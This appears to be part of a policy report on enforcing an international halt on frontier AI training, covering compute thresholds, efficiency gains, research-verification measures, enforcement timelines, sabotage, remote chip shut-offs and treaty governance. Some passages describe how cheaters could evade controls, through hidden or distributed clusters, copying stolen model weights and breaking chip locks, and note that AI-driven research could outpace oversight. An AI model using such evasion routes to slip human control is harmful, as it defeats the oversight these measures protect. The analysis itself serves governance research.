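An American case shows how such a law can be used far outside its purpose. In 2006 and 2007 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, tried to hurt a former friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband by repeatedly putting irritant chemicals on the woman's car, letterbox and front door. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Local police did little, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

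In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn this conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. The other three justices thought the law did cover it, but that Congress had no power to extend the law that far.

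Bond gives owners of home computers only limited protection, because the majority decided how to read an unclear law and left open whether Congress could write a clear one. A law against secret AI training that expressly covered personal computers would pass the majority's test, though it might fail on other constitutional grounds.

An AI treaty could use the same division of labour. Inspectors would check the large sites, and national law would make it a crime to train a forbidden model anywhere, so that police could act on a tip before anyone was harmed. This arrangement works as long as a forbidden run needs equipment that somebody might notice.

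### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding better ways to design models, choose data and train, so reaching a given capability takes less computation every year. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take this much after t years:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ r<sup>t</sup>

With r = 3, it takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after four years and 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> after eight. A single H100 at full speed could do the eight-year computation in six months.

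The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and found a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the data.

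The best recent figure is probably tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. It takes the earlier studies into account and covers all the computation in training, including post-training. The 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and the writer, Anson Ho, says his guess might change from day to day.

If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs only 10<sup>22</sup> after four years. The table shows when training it would fit within each of three limits. It assumes that a good gaming card is a fifth as fast as an H100, and it ignores the card's small memory, which would make training a large model on it very awkward.

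| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fits under a 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling | 16 H100s can do it in a year | One gaming card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end, Epoch AI) | 6.6 years | 7.6 years | 14 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 4.2 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold (best guess, Epoch AI) | 2.0 years | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
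| 50-fold (high end, Epoch AI) | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |

The last column is the least reliable. If efficiency improved tenfold a year for eight years, a single H100 could do the whole job in 17 minutes, which is implausible. Ho raises the same doubt about past progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models that aren't very different in design.

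Part of the explanation may be that the gains are much bigger for big runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main inventions of the period on small models. They could account for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, whereas an earlier study had put the total at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Slower progress at small scale would make hobbyists less of a concern. But the experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, thousands of times less than a gaming card could do in a year, so they provide little direct evidence about the sizes of training run that matter to a treaty.

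Better data is another part. Developers now train models partly on text written by stronger models, which can save a lot of computation. During a halt, nobody could lawfully build even stronger models to write such text, but the existing ones would remain.

The risk also depends on what a cheater wants to build. MIRI's figures measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a capability that some model already has. If a halt leaves existing models in use, a group that spends years reproducing one of them poses little threat. The danger is a group that goes beyond them, and nobody has measured how quickly that would become cheaper while the leading companies were not developing more advanced models.

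Developers can also improve a model without exceeding a training limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and that letting a model work longer on each answer improves it with no training at all. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair if governments never update the threshold. Lowering it regularly would keep it effective for longer, but each reduction would extend the rules to more people.

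### More computers or more people

Governments can respond to better methods by lowering the limits, which means monitoring more computers, or by restricting the research that produces the methods, which means monitoring more people.

There is some room to lower the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that would outlaw training above a set ceiling. The ceilings range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a difference of three years' progress at the tenfold rate. The size at which owners must register their chips could also fall. If 300,000 AI chips lie outside the large data centres, as in the earlier illustration, registering them all would add at most 300,000 entries. Many of the owners would be universities and small firms, and a few would be hobbyists. Registering gaming computers too would put tens of millions of homes on the register. Barnett (2026),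 in *The Closing Window*, thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Restricting research affects far fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the draft treaty's estimate of tens of thousands at most, though counting every software engineer would raise that to tens of millions. But research rules would cover what people work on, whom they work with and what they may publish, while a chip register records only that someone owns a machine.

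Controlling chips alone would not stop the research. Scher cites an earlier study that found about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher also points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to find.

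### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments verify a ban on some AI research, without settling what the ban should cover. The paper groups them by whether they deal with secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of dangerous technology. For the surveillance argument, it is more useful to sort them by whom they watch:

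| Who comes under watch | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | Whistleblower channels; public orders from leaders to comply; training for researchers about the rules |
| Companies, chips and models | 14 | Automated code review; resident auditors; record-keeping; signed statements of compliance; tests for unexplained gains in capability; checks on chip design and chip factories; reviews of training methods and data; monitoring of chip use; chips that run only approved models; keeping models that can do AI research from being built or spread; protecting algorithms and data |
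| Known researchers, staff, officials and suspects | 8 | Interviews; lie detectors; intelligence on known targets; search warrants; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; registering research plans; review before publication |
| People nobody has identified in advance | 3 | Intelligence to find unknown projects; sting operations; scanning what users ask AI systems |

The boundaries are rough, since an auditor who works inside a company all day also watches its staff. Still, 17 of the 28 watch nobody or mainly companies and machines, and many have ordinary precedents. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Its financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

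A more intrusive proposal, from AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, is to place American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to staff messages, work logs and code. This would be very unpleasant to work under, but it would affect only the employees of a few companies. It would not cover groups working outside those companies.

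The measures aimed at known researchers are more troubling because they can intrude on people's lives outside work. Researchers would have to explain their work in regular interviews and might need permission to publish. Ramez Naam's objection that such plans violate free speech is a stretch for chip registers, but it has force here. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone thinks of them. But few people outside government ever had reason to work on such designs, whereas the methods that improve AI are also ordinary computer science.

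Scher writes that some of the 28 measures "might be undesirable upon further inspection", but doesn't name them. The order of the list may indicate which, because each group runs from the most promising measure to the least, with loss of privacy counted among the drawbacks. Lie detectors and sting operations come last among the methods for finding secret projects. Scher adds that without careful safeguards governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but that whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk.

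Scanning people's conversations with AI systems comes closest to pervasive surveillance, and Scher counts it among the best ways to monitor declared organisations. Software would check every question and answer for signs that someone was using an AI model for forbidden research, and would pass only suspicious cases to a person. Many AI companies already run similar software to catch other misuse. Under a treaty, governments would have a say in what the software looked for, and the scanning could affect many people, since more than a billion use AI.

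A halt requires reading people's conversations with AI models only if those models are good enough to do the forbidden research. Allowing chips to run only approved models that can't do such research would make this unnecessary. It is hard, though, to show that a model can't do something. Developers could remove the relevant skills or train a model to refuse, but Scher says neither method is robust yet.

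Private rule-breakers are probably the smallest part of the problem. Scher expects rogue academics and poorly funded groups to make slow progress unless they find a completely new approach. Making the research illegal would also deter most people. By Scher's informal and admittedly speculative estimate, effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level.

### Phones, laptops and scattered machines

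A group without a data centre might try to link many machines over the internet. The largest run of this kind reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, used proper AI chips in different places. Phones and laptops would do much worse, because they have little memory and slow connections.

That 0.1 per cent is less reassuring during a halt than it is today, because the frontier would no longer be moving away. If better methods brought a tenfold gain each year, they would make up a thousandfold difference in three years. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models scattered clusters of AI chips, each too small to need registering under MIRI's draft treaty, and finds that together they could exceed the draft's training ceiling. Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, backed by chip tracking,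 forensic accounting and whistleblowers. All of these measures focus on AI chips and the people who buy them in quantity.

Barnett also mentions having internet providers look for traffic patterns that suggest distributed training. The providers wouldn't need to read any messages, but they would have to examine everyone's connection to find the few that mattered. This is routine monitoring of the general population's communications, and Barnett concedes that competent adversaries might evade it. Governments would do better to focus on chips. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving small-scale computing alone, which protects privacy but leaves that computing unverified.

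Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and personal computers. If eight billion are in use, that is 400 to 800 million devices. No government could enlist that many in secret, let alone a private group.

The plan has two measures for use if world production of devices is heading for about twice its current level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. One is to cap production and let manufacturers trade permits. The other is to have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, with no cap on the redesigned chips. The two could be used together. Both apply to manufacturers, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop, although it might cost more.

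Device production seems the wrong thing to watch under a halt, because better methods have the same effect as more devices and could arrive much sooner. At the tenfold rate, the number of devices needed for a given capability halves in under four months, so the 400 to 800 million would fall to 4 to 8 million after two years and to 40,000 to 80,000 after four. At the twofold rate, the number would still be 25 to 50 million after four years, far too many to hide. As with hidden data centres, the problem is smaller under Plan A itself.

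Redesigned chips would help only as people replaced their old devices, and somebody would probably try to unlock the new ones. Scher notes that the closest precedent, the software locks meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

### How long a halt could hold

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. At the rates in the table above, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would last about two years. These estimates are compatible because developers could make better models under the ceiling from the first day, but would need longer to achieve a capability under it that now takes a hundred times that much computation.

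A halt would itself slow the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better methods come from experiments, at a pace that depends on how much computing power researchers have and how hard new ideas are to find. If ideas get harder to find and computing power stops growing, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. The model leaves out the number and skill of the researchers. It may also overstate how much computing power they need, since many innovations took fewer than eight H100s.

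The next table starts from the tenfold rate and slows it down. "A third" means that three years of research under a halt would achieve what one year does now.

| Pace of research compared with today | Yearly fall in computation needed | Fits under a 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling | One gaming card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| A third | 2.2-fold | 6 years | 13 years |
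| A tenth | 1.3-fold | 20 years | 42 years |

If the pace fell in proportion to Scher's estimate of the remaining effort, the bottom row would be about right or even pessimistic. The pace probably wouldn't fall that far, because some of the most determined people would carry on, and they would start with the most promising ideas. A halt with a low ceiling and moderately effective research rules might therefore last about five to ten years before governments had to choose between monitoring personal computers and accepting more risk. Without research rules, they might face that choice in two to four years. For comparison, the AI Futures Project wants Plan A to delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

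These figures all assume that people do the research. Once an AI model can do it, a secret group needs only the model and some chips, and governments can't interview or prosecute a model as they could human researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. They already do a growing share at the leading companies, so a halt that began today would have less time than the table suggests, and one that began in 2030 might have very little.

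## From detecting a violation to stopping it

In January 1961, when most of the debate over a nuclear test ban was about how to detect secret tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection alone would not deter a violator. He warned that a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

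### What a cheat expects to lose

Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions to a violation in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion may turn against the cheat. The injured country may respond politically, and it may also build the forces it would have had without the treaty, or go further and punish the cheat.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He also thought the threat to rearm was weak, since a cheat who succeeds gains an advantage and one who fails is no worse off than without a treaty. Punishment deters more, but it requires the injured country to spend more on defence and risk an arms race, and that country may decide that other policies matter more.

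Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much the response to a violation matters. In the earlier invented example, monitors had to detect 16 per cent of attempts, assuming that the cheat lost the deal every time it was caught. If governments respond to only half the violations they detect, monitors have to detect about 32 per cent. If governments respond to fewer than 16 per cent of detected violations, even perfect monitoring isn't enough.

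Governments are most likely to respond when a violation threatens them directly. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. A dangerous AI could threaten everyone, which should make a coalition easier to form, but only among governments that believe in the danger. Governments that don't can dispute the evidence, and Roberts suspects that some of America's allies found this more convenient than joining sanctions.

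### Days or months to act

A response also has to arrive in time. The length of a training run is:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. At about 40 per cent, an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 10,000 chips therefore takes:

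10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days

| Chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft halt agreement, by Scher and colleagues, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's governing council then called a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the council's own decisions, so the week shown in the table for each one is an assumption. The inspection length in the table comes from the chemical weapons treaty.

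| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| The accused government explains itself | 5 |
| The council agrees to an inspection (assumed) | 7 |
| The host opens the site | 1 |
| Inspectors do their work (assumed) | 3.5 |
| Governments agree on a response (assumed) | 7 |
| Total | 23.5 |

This leaves about five days to act against a 10<sup>26</sup> run on 100,000 chips, and only if somebody becomes suspicious on the first day. On 10,000 chips, it leaves almost nine months. Governments have usually been much slower. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria four years after the attacks of March 2017.

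A low limit on training computation leaves more time to stop a violation. A violator with 100,000 chips would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after seven hours but need another four weeks to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If models only become dangerous at the higher figure, crossing the lower one would give warning, provided inspectors measure computation continuously. They may get more notice of a hidden data centre, because its owner has to build it before training anything.

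### When the model already exists

These figures assume that the cheat starts without a trained model. A thief could copy a trained model with a trillion one-byte parameters in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The thief could run it immediately or train it further. Further training on 10,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in seven hours.

Switching off the data centre that trained a model wouldn't delete copies stored elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

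A model that can do AI research might shorten the time further. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that AI systems improving their successors could advance too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that, in most projections, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months to years. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish, so basing a treaty on the slower estimate would be a large gamble.

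### Cutting off chips and money

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If the council found that a member had broken the rules, it could call for sanctions or require the member to give up hardware. Governments could also freeze assets and refuse visas.

Cutting off a country's chip supply is too slow to stop a training run that has begun. A country with 100,000 working chips can finish a month of training without new deliveries. The cutoff is more useful as a threat, because a government that wants a modern AI industry would lose years of supplies. The threat is weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips.

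Sanctions have had mixed results against North Korea. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping bring North Korea to a nuclear agreement in the 1990s. But North Korea later left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed didn't end its programme. Iklé had predicted that economic penalties would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones.

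### Switching chips off from a distance

A remote shut-off would be fast enough. The draft allows inspectors to require chips that the council can disable if it can't verify compliance. But the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. If either were suspected of a violation, it could veto both the shut-off and a challenge inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country has no vote on a challenge inspection.

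Scher and colleagues mention two ways around this but include neither in the draft. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. The licensing system would eventually stop a smuggled chip too, unless someone broke the lock. Locks able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, according to an estimate they cite, and hidden chips made before then would keep running.

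### Sabotage and strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence through the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would watch one another's AI projects and, if one seemed about to upset the balance of power, escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical attack.

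MIRI objects that sabotage mostly delays a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of the model, and an attack rarely reaches all the hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Destroying the same share of 100,000 AI chips would lengthen a 29-day training run by less than four days, not counting the time lost in restarting it.

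The two sides also disagree about what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors would threaten it mainly over fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks that threshold comes too late and is too hard to observe from abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements.

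For a halt, MIRI has the better argument. MIRI would set limits earlier, on chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can observe. A registry and a training ceiling would provide such limits, and a government that wanted to comply would know how to stay within them.

Force could still start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. It adds that AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to stop rival states from spying and sabotage, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable security. Governments also do not know how their rivals would react, because states' red lines on AI are unclear (*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, 2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence carries a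 substantial risk of escalation, but notes that an unrestrained race does too.

### Force under the draft agreement

The draft is unusually explicit about the use of force. It would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

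A government that used force would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. But because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A nuclear power would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate after an attack on its data centres.

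A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips might succeed before others could stop it. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

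### Computers within a rival's reach

Plan A would expand computing power during the deal, so it needs a way to keep the new chips out of any later race. The AI Futures Project calls the proposed method "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its exposed sites before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips that reflected the balance of power before the deal, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds the option of kill switches that the rival controls.

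The AI Futures Project's plan says little about how governments would settle a dispute before resorting to destruction. The LessWrong essay that raised the privacy objection to the plan cites an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI models to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree. The essay's author doubts that either country would risk much of its economy on such a process. One of the plan's authors replied that openness and mutual threat would still be better than the present, and asked for better ideas.

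The trigger is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. One side might also destroy the computers for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending on them less than the other side's. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. These are serious objections, and an agreed procedure for disputes would answer only some of them.

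The co-author sees about a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously declines within ten years. At the same yearly rate, the chance over twenty years would be about 75 per cent. That is discouraging for a halt that might have to last decades, although a halt would differ from Plan A in ways that could make it more or less durable.

### Does enforcement need a world government?

The case for a world government starts with the great powers' ability to veto action by the UN Security Council. Chatham House, a British think tank, also notes that the UN generally can't override sovereign states on technology. No coalition can safely attack a country with nuclear weapons, and a violator that built an obedient superintelligence might be impossible to punish. Enforcement would therefore have to stop every violator before it got that far, which seems to require an authority stronger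 than any state.

However, states already enforce treaties without such an authority. The chemical weapons treaty restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that haven't joined, and national courts punish private offenders. Washington and Moscow kept limits on their missiles for decades partly because each could rearm if the other cheated.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a coalition of major powers could deter the rest, using force as a last resort. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. It also argues that leaders who understood that building superintelligence was suicide would have no reason to cheat. But it concedes that a leader who believed they had a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone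 might take the risk.

The precedents mostly involve strong countries coercing weaker ones. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Iraq accepted intrusive inspections only after losing a war. Russia faced few consequences for keeping its military laboratories closed when the trilateral talks collapsed. A coalition could therefore probably enforce a halt against most countries, but the United States and China would have to deter each other.

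A world government wouldn't remove that problem. The United States and China would first have to create it and give it enough force to defeat either of them. Two governments willing to do that could almost certainly agree on a halt without a world government.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

The fear of permanent emergency powers is harder to answer. Chips have many more everyday uses than uranium, so whoever could switch them off would have power over much of the economy.

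The draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the training limits, the size limit for unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This restrains an overzealous official, but not the two governments on the council.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a record over several years of solving problems in controlling AI, but leave the details open. Any change needs consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could refuse to end the agreement. This rule protects the halt from an impatient government, but it also lets a government that has come to like its powers under the agreement keep them.

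A treaty could require each country's emergency powers to expire every few years unless its legislature renewed them, and let courts hear complaints in the meantime. That would protect Americans more than people in China, where the legislature and the courts answer to the Communist Party. The renewal votes would also give opponents of the halt a regular chance to end it.
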